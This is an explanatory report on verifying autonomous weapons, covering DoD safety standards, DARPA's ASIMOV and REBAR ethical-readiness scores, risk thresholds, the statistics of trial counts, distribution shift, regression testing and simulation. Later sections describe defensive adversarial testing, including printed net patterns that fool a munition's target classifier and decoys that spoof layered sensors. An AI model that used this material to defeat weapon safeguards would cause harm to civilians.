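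The 2012 text defines an accident in terms of unintentional death, injury or damage, and contains little about civilians in war. The Pentagon issued an amendment, Change 1, on 27 September 2023. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, it adds a definition of civilian harm and includes measures to reduce that harm among the requirements a programme may have to identify. The plan behind the amendment gave examples of useful features, such as a way to abort an attack after launch and a warhead with adjustable power. Hales lists no change to the risk tables, so the amendment makes it clearer that civilian deaths count but does not specify how many are unacceptable.

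### Who accepts the remaining risk?

The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that "the appropriate acceptance authority" is willing to accept without further measures. The Pentagon's acquisition instructions determine which official has this authority. That official must accept each known risk before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to it, including during tests. If the risk proves greater than expected after fielding, someone must accept the revised risk.

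For serious and high risks, a user representative of equivalent rank to the accepting official must also agree formally, which makes it harder for a programme office to impose a dangerous weapon on soldiers. The farmer on the tractor has no such representative, although a mistake by the classifier is more dangerous to him than to the crew that launched the munition. Lawyers and the senior reviewers under DoDD 3000.09 have to protect his interests.

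### ASIMOV and scores for ethical readiness

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, invited proposals in January 2024 for a programme to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to carry it out. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) set out a two-phase, 24-month plan. It proposed autonomy readiness levels modelled on technology readiness levels and based on the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI. Contractors would break each principle down into things that testers can observe in simulated missions, such as whether the weapon respects a no-strike list or can disengage.

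DARPA set targets for the quality of the benchmarks:

| Property | Meaning | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of test scenarios that the benchmark can assess | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which it returns the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far contractors can cut the number of inputs without losing much coverage | None | To be decided |

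The definitions are less precise than the percentages. DARPA's coverage example counts a scenario as covered if the benchmark measures it "correctly, or without outputting an error", but a benchmark can run without an error and still give the wrong answer. Its repeatability example counts how many of 50 similar scenarios receive the same score, so a benchmark that made the same mistake every time would do well. The solicitation also describes DoDD 3000.09 as leaving "no room for error", although the directive allows failures at "acceptable levels".

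DARPA awarded seven contracts, to Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the University of New South Wales and four others. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said in an announcement by DARPA (2024). If the agency took up the optional second year, the work should finish around the end of 2026. Performance thresholds were due for the lower readiness levels after the first phase and for the higher levels after the second, but the programme page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, lists no thresholds or other results.

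*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a DARPA-funded scale developed with Lockheed Martin. A proposed use scores 0 if a military lawyer judges it illegal and 1 if the lawyer judges that it meets the legal minimum. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that minimum. Letters record extra ethical qualities, such as deliberate efforts to reduce civilian harm beyond what the law requires. In the paper's example, an armed drone finds an enemy convoy inside an authorised zone, close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi.

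Keeping the letters separate from the number is sensible, because good marks for honour then cannot make up for an illegal attack. The number is harder to interpret, because an attack on the convoy is either lawful or not, and it is unclear what "20% better than lawful" would mean. The lawyer also still has to decide whether the attack deserves a 1, which is the most difficult question in the example.

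*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed scoring method. It breaks the five principles down into 135 observable items and varies conditions such as weather and the number of bystanders across thousands of simulated flights. In the demonstration, a small drone searches an area and reports assets such as a mobile radar.

Each item has a difficulty from 0 to 100. When several conditions affect an item, the easiest one sets its difficulty, so that a weapon cannot earn a high score from a trial that was hard in only one way. In the sample table for recognising vehicles, a flight in the thickest fog has a difficulty of only 10 if it takes place at noon, because noon is the easiest time of day. The rule therefore labels a flight that may be nearly impossible as easy.

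The method then combines the items. A weapon's score for a run is the difficulty of the easiest item it passed, and its "confidence" is the share of checks it passed. In their worked example, three items have difficulties of 30, 80 and 50:

| | Item at 30 | Item at 80 | Item at 50 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |
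| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

Failing the easiest item raised the score. A weapon that passed everything in both runs would have scored 30, below the 40 in the example. Diller and colleagues chose this method because it tracks successes and failures separately, and a reader who looks at both figures will see that something went wrong. But officials often see only one number on a slide, as they do with TRLs. The word "confidence" could also mislead them, because here it means a pass rate, not the statistical confidence in the munition's requirement.

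Much of the "ethical difficulty" in *REBAR* is also difficulty in detecting objects. Its easiest type of scenario is an object in an open field on a clear day, and its hardest is one in clutter on a rainy day. DARPA wanted to study how weapons reason about ethical problems, not how well they detect objects. Diller and colleagues partly address this by letting testers replace the camera's detections with perfect ones. If the drone still makes a bad decision, detection errors did not cause it.

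### Proposals for risk thresholds

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose thresholds that governments could share. They adapt the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's method of considering the source of a danger, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what others have done to reduce it. For the example munition, these might be the classifier's errors, the farmers in the area, their lack of warning, and the operator's ability to call off a dive.

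The result goes into a table with five grades of severity and five bands of likelihood, which sorts weapons into negligible, low, high and extreme risk. The likelihood bands are very wide for a weapon. The lowest covers probabilities from 0 to 0.20, and an event in that band counts as low risk even if its severity is "major". A munition that hit a farmer in 1 of 1,000 launches would get the same grade as one that did so in 1 of 10. Other researchers have criticised such tables in general. Blanchard and colleagues present this one as a starting point, but governments would need much narrower bands before they could use it.

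Their treatment of uncertainty is more useful. They would adjust each likelihood according to whether the knowledge behind it is strong, medium or weak, so a low error rate based on weak knowledge could count the same as a higher rate based on strong knowledge. If the munition's developer reported one mistake in 5,000 simulated flights but had never checked the simulator against real farmland, officials could treat the risk as greater than one in 5,000.

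Blanchard and colleagues also consider how much risk a community should tolerate. They use a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy that weighs a principle, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, against a competing interest, such as national security:

weight = (interference with the principle × its general importance) / (importance of the competing interest here × its general importance)

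A higher result favours protecting the principle. Suppose governments give both sides the same general importance, rate the munition's interference with the principle at 4, and rate the need to stop an enemy column at 2. The result is 2, which favours restricting the munition. If they rate the need at 16, the result falls to 0.25 and favours using the munition, even though the weapon and its error rate are unchanged. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign their own numbers to legal principles, because governments have not agreed on any and any choice could look arbitrary. They would leave the thresholds to a forum of governments, armed forces, humanitarian organisations and others.

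### Objections to numerical requirements

Their reluctance points to a weakness in the munition's requirement. The test data don't show that 1 in 1,000 is the right limit. Whether five strikes on non-targets in 5,000 launches are tolerable depends on what the army gains and who bears the risk. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) discusses deriving the weights automatically for a simulated weapon that must balance protecting its own side against proportionality, but someone still has to choose the method and the considerations that go into it.

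But officials make the same value judgment when they approve a weapon without a number, and others can at least dispute a limit written before the trials. The limit should be a maximum, and programmes should keep trying to reduce risk below it. Under MIL-STD-882E, they should reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow. The law of war also requires feasible precautions in each attack, so a commander who can see a school bus beside the tank cannot excuse an attack by citing the system's good average performance.

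More practically, a programme can meet the requirement while defeating its purpose. A developer might raise the classifier's threshold so high that the munition fails to attack most tanks, or persuade the army to hold the trials where there is little traffic. Strikes on empty sheds and full buses also count equally, so a change that prevented ten strikes on sheds but caused five on buses would look like progress.

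The army can deal with most of this by combining several requirements. One might be a minimum share of tanks destroyed in the same trials, which would fail a munition that is safe only because it does nothing. Another could be a much lower limit for medical vehicles and buses. Testers could also keep some of the objects and locations secret from the developer. Each addition makes the trials longer and more expensive, and very low limits for rare objects may be impossible to verify with test flights alone. The army will have to choose the few harms that matter most and accept weaker evidence on the others.

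The directive's call for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" is the hardest phrase to turn into a number. A tester could measure how often operators stop a wrong dive, but an operator who stopped every dive would score 100% without judging anything. The appropriate level of judgment also depends on the setting. An operator may need to decide only where and when the munition searches over an empty training area, but may need to look at each target near a village. And some decisions have no error rate. Two competent commanders could disagree about whether destroying one tank is worth the danger to the hospital beside it, and no trial could establish which was right.

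Tests can still check whether operators are able to exercise judgment at all. Suppose operators need six seconds to recognise an ambulance on the screen, but the munition strikes four seconds after it begins its dive. The operators cannot be the safeguard against mistakenly striking an ambulance, however well they score in training. Testers could also ask operators to predict where the munition will make errors, to check whether they know its limits. A programme could set pass marks for operators' time, information and understanding, and fail any design that falls short. If a design passes, the senior reviewers still have to decide whether the judgment it allows is appropriate for the army's intended missions.

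## How many tests does a reliability claim need?

The army requires 95% confidence that the example munition will strike a non-target in at most one of every 1,000 activations. Showing this would take 2,995 trial flights even if none of them struck a non-target, and few missile programmes fly more than a few dozen.

### The zero-failure formula

Let *p* be the highest failure rate the army will accept. A munition whose true failure rate is exactly *p* gets through one flight without a failure with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent flights with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The army wants a munition that bad to have little chance of passing. If *C* is the confidence, that chance should be no more than 1 − *C*, so testers solve:

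(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Testers round the result up. At 95% confidence, it is close to 3/*p*. To allow for one failure, they add the probability of exactly one failure, *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left side and find *n* by trial and error.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Flights needed with no failures | Flights needed with one failure |
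|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The 95% confidence figure describes the test, so it does not mean that a munition that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

Good weapons can also fail the test. A munition that fails on average once in 10,000 flights, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 flights. If the army plans from the start for 4,740 flights and permits one failure, the same munition has only an 8% chance of failing the test.

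The army has to choose between these plans before the first flight. If it starts with the shorter plan and extends the trial only after a failure, a munition at the limit gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Sequential testing methods account for repeated looks at the results, and the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends them, but testers must still set the stopping rules in advance.

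### How many trials do real programmes run?

Lockheed Martin's JASSM cruise missile succeeded in 15 of 16 test shots scored by an independent board, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It's Official*. The Air Force had put a production contract on hold until it knew the result. A longer-range version later succeeded in 20 of 21 flights in its operational test, according to the company in Defense Daily. At 95% confidence, the first result rules out only failure rates above about 26%, and the second only those above about 21%.

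Other programmes have less test data. By the end of fiscal 2025, the US Navy had attempted four shots in the current test series of a new missile that homes in on enemy radars, according to *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. Only one of that year's three attempts succeeded. The office judged the data insufficient for even a preliminary assessment of the missile's effectiveness.

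These programmes tested whether a missile usually works. That was not necessarily careless, since a commander can fire a second missile if one in ten misses. Hitting a bus is a different kind of failure, which the army wants to be far rarer. Showing that a failure is very rare takes far more trials than showing that a missile usually works.

The example munition would be cheaper to test than a cruise missile, because a version with an inert warhead could land and fly again. But at ten flights a day, 2,995 flights would take 300 days, and the munition's operating envelope covers only the 153 days from May to September. The trial would take almost two summers even if no days were lost to weather. By then, a developer who retrains the classifier every month would have replaced it more than a dozen times.

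Engineers need fewer tests when they can use theory to predict what happens between the test points. They can determine a wing's strength without breaking 3,000 wings. But the Department of Defense's guidebook warns that machine learning components may lack any physical model that consistently predicts their outputs, so testers have to rely on comprehensive tests of the whole system instead.

Testing the parts separately does not reduce the number of tests needed either. The army allowed the classifier 6 of the 10 failures permitted in 10,000 activations, and demonstrating that rate by flights alone would take 4,992 flights. Showing that the munition leaves its search area no more than once in 10,000 activations would take almost 30,000. Testing parts saves effort only when the tests are much cheaper than full flights or when engineers have other evidence, such as a proof that the autopilot's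 code keeps the munition inside its search area.

### Independent trials

The formula holds only if the trials are independent and testers draw them from the conditions of use. A classifier normally gives the same answer for the same picture, so replaying one recording 3,000 times amounts to one trial. Flying 3,000 times over one farm is better, because the light and the viewing angle change, but the munition still passes the same tractors.

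Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. If testers make *m* flights over each farm, and ρ measures how alike the results from one farm are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different farms) to 1 (identical), then:

effective number of flights = total flights / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 30 flights over each of 100 farms and a ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 flights provide about as much evidence as 770 independent ones. If no flight failed, the results would support an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 1 in 260, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent flights would support. Testers rarely know ρ in advance, so the safest course is to visit more farms and fly fewer times over each.

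Failures in use can be correlated too. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about five mistakes would be expected over 5,000 launches. They may be spread over a war, but if all five come from one unusual type of farm machine that farmers bring out in the same week, they may happen in one afternoon, before anyone thinks of stopping the launches.

### When the conditions of use differ from the trials

A trial is evidence only about what testers tried. The War Zone reported in *Pentagon Still Unsure About Lethality Of Dark Eagle Hypersonic Missile* that the US Army had fired the missile from its launch trailer, but the Pentagon still did not know how lethal it was.

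Distribution shift, a difference between the data from testing and the data a system meets in use, can make a precise result badly wrong. In the example munition's trials, all the tanks stand in open fields, and the munition hits a non-target in 0.1% of flights. In the war, the enemy parks its tanks in farmyards in 10% of missions. There the munition often hits the tractor or the barn beside the tank, and its failure rate is 5%. The overall rate is:

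(0.90 × 0.1%) + (0.10 × 5%) = 0.09% + 0.50% = 0.59%

This is nearly six times the tested rate. In 5,000 launches the army expects 5 strikes on non-targets and gets about 30, 25 of them in farmyards. More test flights over open fields would have made the 0.1% figure more certain but left the 5% figure unknown.

The munition can fail the requirement even if only a small share of its missions takes place where it performs badly. If its failure rate in open fields were 0.05%, half the allowed rate, its overall failure rate would reach the limit once 1% of missions took place in farmyards.

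Testers can find such a large problem in few flights if they test in the right condition. By the zero-failure formula, 59 flights over farmyards have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure when the true failure rate there is 5%. A programme with a fixed budget should therefore not spend all of it on the most common condition. The army's added limit of 1 in 100 for each condition forces testers to spread their flights out. But ten conditions at 299 flights each take 2,990 flights, almost as many as the main requirement.

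Sometimes a weapon's own side causes the shift by using it in a new way. American engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook. The crews could judge whether the new technique was working. If commanders find a new use for the example munition, nobody is on board to notice if the classifier does badly at it.

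### Why an adversary is not a fixed distribution

The enemy decides where to park its tanks, so the share of missions in farmyards is not fixed at the 10% used in the calculation. If enemy commanders notice that munitions miss more often in farmyards, they can move every tank into a farmyard. The overall failure rate then rises from 0.59% to 5%, 50 times the tested rate, even though neither the munition nor the farmyards have changed.

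When an enemy can choose the conditions, the army should look at the munition's highest failure rate among the conditions the enemy has the means to create, rather than the average across conditions. The Department of Defense's directive similarly requires weapons to function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries". The enemy also has the most reason to change the conditions in which the munition does best, so good trial results in those conditions can become less relevant.

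The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015) noted that other actors make their own decisions in response to an autonomous system, so it can face more situations than anyone could test. DOT&E still listed the need for realistic and emerging threats in tests among the five main challenges in its review of US missile defence for fiscal 2025.

Testers can ask a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to look for weaknesses. The team's findings are valuable, but its success rate doesn't measure how often the system will fail in use. If a red team tries 50 disguises and 3 of them fool the classifier, a competent enemy will use those 3 and drop the other 47, so the munition's failure rate against disguises is not 6%. If none of the 50 works, the army knows only that this team did not find a working disguise in the time it had. The Department of Defense's guidebook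 says that assumptions about adversaries in such tests may not represent real threats.

Testing against an enemy is still useful. It can show that the cheap and obvious countermeasures fail, so the enemy would have to find expensive ones. Real enemies have limited time, money and information. They may never learn why a munition missed, and a change that defeats the classifier may be too awkward to use. For example, a tank under three layers of netting can't easily fire. But test results hold only until the enemy adapts, and no statistical formula can predict when that will happen.

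### Learning more from fewer flights

Testers can reduce the number of flights in several ways. Designed experiments and combinatorial testing help them find failures. Bayesian statistics and simulation can replace some of the flights needed to support a claim about the failure rate, but they require further assumptions.

In a designed experiment, testers change several conditions at once according to a plan. Seven conditions with two settings each, such as high or low sun, give 128 combinations. If the conditions do not interact, a standard plan can estimate the separate effect of each one from 8 of those combinations. But if low sun and haze are each harmless and together blind the camera, testers who fly only those eight may miss the problem or attribute it to something else. They can relax the assumption by flying more combinations. Eight flights are also very unlikely to produce a failure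 that occurs once in 1,000 flights, so testers have to measure something that varies on every flight, such as how far each tractor's score fell below the threshold. The 2015 strategy questioned how well designed experiments work for software that adapts its decisions to an unpredictable environment.

Combinatorial testing starts from the idea that most failures need only a few conditions to coincide. The Department of Defense's guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions to trillions of combinations of conditions, so nobody can try them all, but testers can try every pair. Four conditions with three settings each have 81 combinations, and these nine flights include every possible pair of settings:

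| Flight | Sun | Air | Tank's position | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Clear | Field | None |
| 2 | High | Haze | Hedge | Weak |
| 3 | High | Dust | Farmyard | Strong |
| 4 | Medium | Clear | Hedge | Strong |
| 5 | Medium | Haze | Farmyard | None |
| 6 | Medium | Dust | Field | Weak |
| 7 | Low | Clear | Farmyard | Weak |
| 8 | Low | Haze | Field | Strong |
| 9 | Low | Dust | Hedge | None |

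If the munition fails only when low sun, dust and a farmyard coincide, all nine flights will succeed. Testers could cover every group of three settings with more flights, but no plan covers a condition they left out of the table. Even with every pair of settings covered, nine flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

Bayesian statistics let the army count evidence from before the trial. In the simplest version, the army treats its earlier evidence as equal to *b* flights without a failure and subtracts *b* from the number it needs. Suppose an earlier model of the munition flew 4,000 times without hitting a non-target. The new model is similar but not identical, so the army counts each old flight as a fraction of a new one:

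| Value of each old flight | Old flights are worth | New flights needed |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 400 | 2,595 |
| One half | 2,000 | 995 |
| Three quarters | 3,000 | None |

The fraction matters more than anything that happens in the new trial. The old flights cannot determine it, so somebody has to judge how alike the two models are. Treating them as alike is reasonable if engineers changed a battery, but much harder to defend if they changed the classifier. An honest programme would write down the fraction and its reasons before the trial, have someone outside the programme check them, and show how a lower fraction changes the answer.

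Simulated flights cost far less than real ones. An accredited simulator supplied the final 42% of the trials required for the F-35 fighter's initial operational test, according to DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report*. The army might run 100,000 simulated flights of the example munition and, as with the older model, count each one as a small fraction of a real flight.

This weighting can be misleading, because a simulator's errors do not average out. If its tractors are too easy to recognise, all 100,000 simulated flights will contain the same error. The army can put a limit on this error by flying real missions, simulating the same missions, and counting how often the munition fails only in reality. The real failure rate cannot exceed the simulated rate plus the rate of these mismatches. However, the zero-failure formula also applies to mismatches. After 299 paired flights without one, the army can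 claim only that they occur in fewer than 1 in 100 missions. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, it would again need about 3,000 real flights. The army can avoid these flights only by arguing from physics that a simulator which is right about the tested missions is right about the others.

Programmes that fire few live shots also have little data to check their simulators against. The Navy's radar-hunting missile had this problem in 2025. Its failed shots yielded little or no data, and the software changes that followed made the problem worse. DOT&E recommended more captive-carry flights, in which an aircraft carries the missile without releasing it.

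### Which evidence survives a software update?

Fast software updates are the obvious response to an enemy who adapts. According to slides from SERC (2024), a systems engineering research centre, the side that repairs and improves its software fastest and most reliably will have the advantage in future wars. DoDD 3000.09 requires fast reprogramming, but it also requires new tests after each change. A programme that updates its software monthly cannot redo all its testing each time if one requirement takes two summers to test, so it has to decide which earlier results it can keep.

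An old result survives if the update could not have affected it. Retraining the example munition's classifier leaves the wings and the fuze as they were, but the effects on other evidence vary:

| Evidence from the old version | Use after retraining |
|---|---|
| Tests of the airframe, fuze and radio | Still valid if nothing else has changed |
| Tests of the autopilot | Valid if the new classifier is as fast and sends its results in the same form |
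| Test pictures and recordings from search flights | Reusable, but testers must score the new classifier on them |
| Recordings of dives | Less useful, because a different decision would have led to a different flight path and different pictures |
| The count of flights without a non-target strike | Earlier evidence at a discount, as in the Bayesian calculation |
| Operators' knowledge of when the classifier errs | Doubtful until they have worked with the new version |

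Programmes can design weapons so that more test evidence stays valid when the software changes. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends code isolation, which keeps safety-critical software separate from the rest so that testers can approve minor changes after limited tests. For the example munition, this would keep the evidence about the autopilot valid when the classifier changes. It would not shorten the tests of the classifier, which is safety-critical because it chooses what to attack.

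The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, warns that several training runs on the same inputs may produce different models. Test results for a classifier therefore apply only to the trained version that was tested, even if a later version is trained by the same method on the same photographs. The manual covers classifiers like the munition's, but it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature.

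### What regression tests show

After an update, programmes run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the change has not broken anything. For the classifier, a computer can do this overnight. Testers might run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recorded encounters with civilian vehicles and compare the answers, which the manual calls differential testing. Suppose the versions disagree on 40 encounters, and the new one is right on 30 of these and wrong on 10.

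If the two versions were equally good and the encounters were independent, a split at least this favourable to the new version would occur by chance about once in 900 comparisons. So 10,000 recordings can give strong evidence that the new version makes fewer mistakes on encounters of this kind, but they cannot show that it meets the limit of one mistake per 500,000 vehicles. The army should also look at the 10 new mistakes one by one. If they all involve ambulances, the new version may be worse for the army's purposes despite its better score.

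Regression tests also can't cover situations that were never recorded, and those may be the reason for the update. If the developer retrained the classifier because the enemy has a new net, the old recordings can show that the munition still copes with the old conditions, but showing that the update worked requires new trials with the new net. Even good scores on the right pictures may not carry over to missions. CNAS (2025), the think tank where Scharre works, points out that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance.

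Repeated testing makes a false pass more likely. Suppose the developer submits a new version every month for a year, each exactly at the failure limit, and the army gives each a fresh trial with a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the army fields whichever version passes, that pass no longer supports a claim of 95% confidence. To keep the chance of any false pass in the year below 5%, each trial would need about 99.6% confidence, or some 5,500 flights without a failure.

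Reusing one set of test pictures is cheaper, but the developer gradually learns what is in it, even if testers report only a pass or a fail. The 2024 manual partly guards against this by requiring an independent test set that testers never share with developers, with no items from the training data and some examples unlike any in that data. It also calls for the set to grow over time, which helps only if testers add new material faster than the developer's successive versions adapt to the old.

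### Does a retrained classifier create a new operating state?

DoDD 3000.09 requires fresh tests for each new or revised operating state. This rule works well for changes to ordinary code. If programmers let the munition resume its search after an abandoned dive, the change appears in the table of permitted transitions, where testers can find it.

Retraining the classifier may not change that table. The munition still searches, tracks, dives and stands down in the same permitted order, but it now dives on different things. The Department of Defense defines an operating state only as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system." Under that definition, a programme could argue that retraining changes no states and requires no tests specific to them, but a tester could also argue that searching is now a "revised" state because the munition behaves differently in it. If a programme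 instead included the classifier's score in the description of each state, the munition would have thousands of states, too many to test individually.

The other rules still apply to a retrained classifier. Programmes must check that an update has not degraded critical safety features, which surely include avoiding non-targets. A substantial change to the algorithms can also require another senior review of the weapon. The 2024 manual requires test plans to state when and how often a programme retrains its models and which regression tests follow. Programmes must also set criteria in advance for what will trigger new operational tests after fielding. For the munition, one criterion might be any new mistake on a medical vehicle. The army would also need to set a maximum number of changed answers, since many small updates can add up to a very different classifier.

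The manual also calls for testers to support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version if the new one performs badly. Reverting is the only software change for which the test evidence is already complete, because testers have already flown that exact software. But if the army updated the classifier because the enemy had started using a new net, the old version's test results come from conditions that no longer apply.

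## What can each verification method establish?

A programme that cannot fly thousands of trials for each software version has to get some of its evidence in other ways. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook describes 29 methods and practices for testing autonomous systems. It is not a directive, although US law requires one of the practices it describes, a modular design with open interfaces between the parts. The guidebook lists the benefits, drawbacks and limits of each method or practice but reports no experiments, so its judgments about how well they work rest mainly on testers' experience.

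The methods respond to two general challenges and 13 specific ones. One general challenge is that testing has to continue throughout a system's life. The other is that testers must examine every step by which a system observes its surroundings, interprets them, decides and acts, because noise or delay in one step can disrupt the others. The specific challenges include vague requirements, poor data and components whose workings testers cannot interpret ("black boxes"), such as the example munition's classifier.

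Systems that keep learning in service are harder still to test. In the guidebook's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might keep it off drivable brown ground. A test result for such a system applies only to the system as it was when tested. The example munition does not learn in flight, so each version stays the same until the next retraining.

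### Simulation and mixed trials

Engineers simulate the example munition by building computer models of its airframe, its camera and the farmland below, then running its software with those models. The Department of Defense recommends using the exact software the weapon will carry. It also prefers government-owned simulators, because a developer has an interest in good results. The government may have to negotiate access to the software in the contract, since developers often treat it as their property.

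Testers can mix simulation with real people and equipment. A constructive test simulates everything, including the people. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment. A live test uses the real system in a real place. The guidebook advises programmes to begin with mostly constructive tests and add real people and hardware as the design matures.

For the example munition, a mixed trial might use a real munition with an inert warhead, a real operator and a real field. A computer would add a simulated tank and school bus to the camera's images. Testers could then see whether the munition targeted the bus, and whether the operator stopped it in time, without putting anyone near the target. A pass would be good evidence about the operator's reactions and the autopilot's response, but weaker evidence about the classifier, because a simulated bus may lack the mud, glare and shadows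 that make a real one hard to recognise.

Engineers therefore have to compare the simulator with real flights, and the guidebook advises them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. Two sets of results can have the same average but very different error rates. Suppose the classifier gives tractors an average score of 0.3 both in simulation and in real flights, and the munition dives on anything that scores above 0.6. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.05 in simulation but 0.10 in real flights. If the scores follow a bell curve, the simulator predicts about one mistaken dive per billion tractors, while the real rate is about one in 740.

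Running a simulation faster than real time can also make it less realistic, because some decision software works properly only in real time. In real time, 100,000 half-hour flights take 50,000 computer-hours, or about three weeks on 100 computers. A programme could finish sooner by simplifying the software's timing, but it might then miss the fault in which the autopilot steers by an old picture.

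### Automated search for failing scenarios

Most simulated flights over open farmland in good light are uneventful, so random sampling wastes much of the computing time. A search program instead uses the results so far to choose which conditions to try next. The Department of Defense describes two kinds of search. An outlier search looks for results far from the usual pattern, such as one tractor with an unusually high score. A boundary search looks for conditions where a small change greatly alters the system's behavior.

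Suppose the munition ignores a tractor when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon but dives on it at 10 degrees. The program tries 20 degrees, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. After eight runs it has located the change to within a tenth of a degree. Testing every tenth of a degree would take about 200 runs. If the change comes at 14 degrees, testers know to try the real munition near that sun angle, and the army might decide not to use it when the sun is below 20 degrees.

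This method works well when there is only one condition and one boundary. When sun, haze, height and vehicle colour all vary, the boundary becomes a complicated surface, and the program has to concentrate its runs where the scores change fastest. It can easily miss a small pocket of failures surrounded by successes. For example, if the munition also dives on tractors when the sun is between 22 and 23 degrees, the search just described would miss these failures.

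A search gives testers a list of specific conditions that led to failures, which they can investigate, but like red teaming, it doesn't give a failure rate. Testers should reproduce the failures in flight where they can, since some may be due to faults in the simulator.

Testers can also randomly vary the light, terrain, sensor noise and objects on the ground in a simulation. Developers use the same technique, domain randomisation, to train software. If testers reuse the developer's settings, they will test the classifier on the kind of variation it was trained on. According to the guidebook, poorly chosen ranges can bias the results.

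In failure path testing, engineers deliberately cause faults, such as freezing the camera picture during a dive, filling the computer's memory or sending the munition a garbled command. A good result shows that the munition handles the tested fault acceptably, perhaps by climbing away. Engineers cannot test every possible fault because there are too many.

### Adversarial testing of the classifier

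An adversarial test of the classifier usually begins on a computer. Testers choose an error, such as missing a tank or mistaking a hay trailer for one, and a program adjusts a pattern until the classifier makes that error. An enemy might cause the second error on purpose to use up the army's munitions or to make the army kill civilians.

The test then has to move outdoors. Suppose testers design 40 patterns that fool the classifier in stored pictures, and print them on nets. Seen from the air, with wrinkles, shadows and changing angles, perhaps nine still fool the classifier at some point in the flight, and only two of those fool it throughout the dive. Those two reveal serious weaknesses. Testers should also keep the other 38, because they may still help an enemy who can improve them.

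How much a pass means depends on how much access and time the testers had. If they had the classifier itself for several months and still found no pattern that worked, they tried more than most enemies could. A pass establishes much less if they had only a week and could only watch the munition fly. The Department of Defense recommends repeating such tests in cycles, as testers learn more about the system and as methods of attack change. For the example munition, a programme should at least repeat them after each retraining, because the new classifier may have new weaknesses.

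The guidebook also advises testing layered defences. Suppose the munition dives only when its camera and a heat sensor both identify a tank. One disguise on a trailer fools the camera in a fifth of flights, and a small stove fools the heat sensor in a tenth. If the disguises work independently, the trailer would fool both sensors in one flight in 50, but if they tend to work on the same flights, for example when the munition approaches from behind, it could fool both in as many as one in ten. Testers therefore have to try the two disguises together.

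### Formal proof

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every case within a precise description of the system, which testing cannot do. In model checking, a program explores every situation that the description allows and looks for one that breaks a rule. In theorem proving, engineers use software to build a mathematical proof that the described system follows its rules. Static analysis examines the code without running it and can find errors such as two processes that wait for each other forever.

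A simple model of the example munition might record its operating state (searching, tracking, diving or standing down), whether the radio link works, whether the munition is inside its search area, near the edge or outside it, whether fuel is low, and whether the operator has ordered it to stop. This gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations, and a computer can check every path between them in moments. The check might show that if the link drops just after a stop order arrives, the software restarts the link and loses the order, and the munition dives. Test flights would reveal this fault only if the link happened to drop in that fraction of a second.

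The number of combinations grows quickly as engineers add detail. Thirty more yes-or-no facts would turn 96 combinations into about 100 billion. Engineers often have to simplify the system and prove something about the simpler version, as explained in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a paper for a working group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. A proof about a simplified munition applies to the real one only if the simplification kept everything that matters to the rule.

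A proof also depends on its assumptions. Engineers might prove that the autopilot keeps the munition inside its search area as long as the navigation error is below 10 metres and the wind stays within the operating envelope. Such a proof could replace most of the almost 30,000 flights otherwise needed to support the claim. But if an enemy's jammer shifts the munition's estimate of its position by 500 metres, the munition can leave the area even though the proof is correct. The remaining flights should therefore test navigation under jamming.

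The classifier's correct behavior is hard even to specify. To prove that it never mistakes a tractor for a tank, engineers would need a mathematical definition of every picture that contains a tractor, and they train a classifier because they lack such a definition. They can prove narrower properties, such as that slight changes in brightness never alter its answer for a particular picture.

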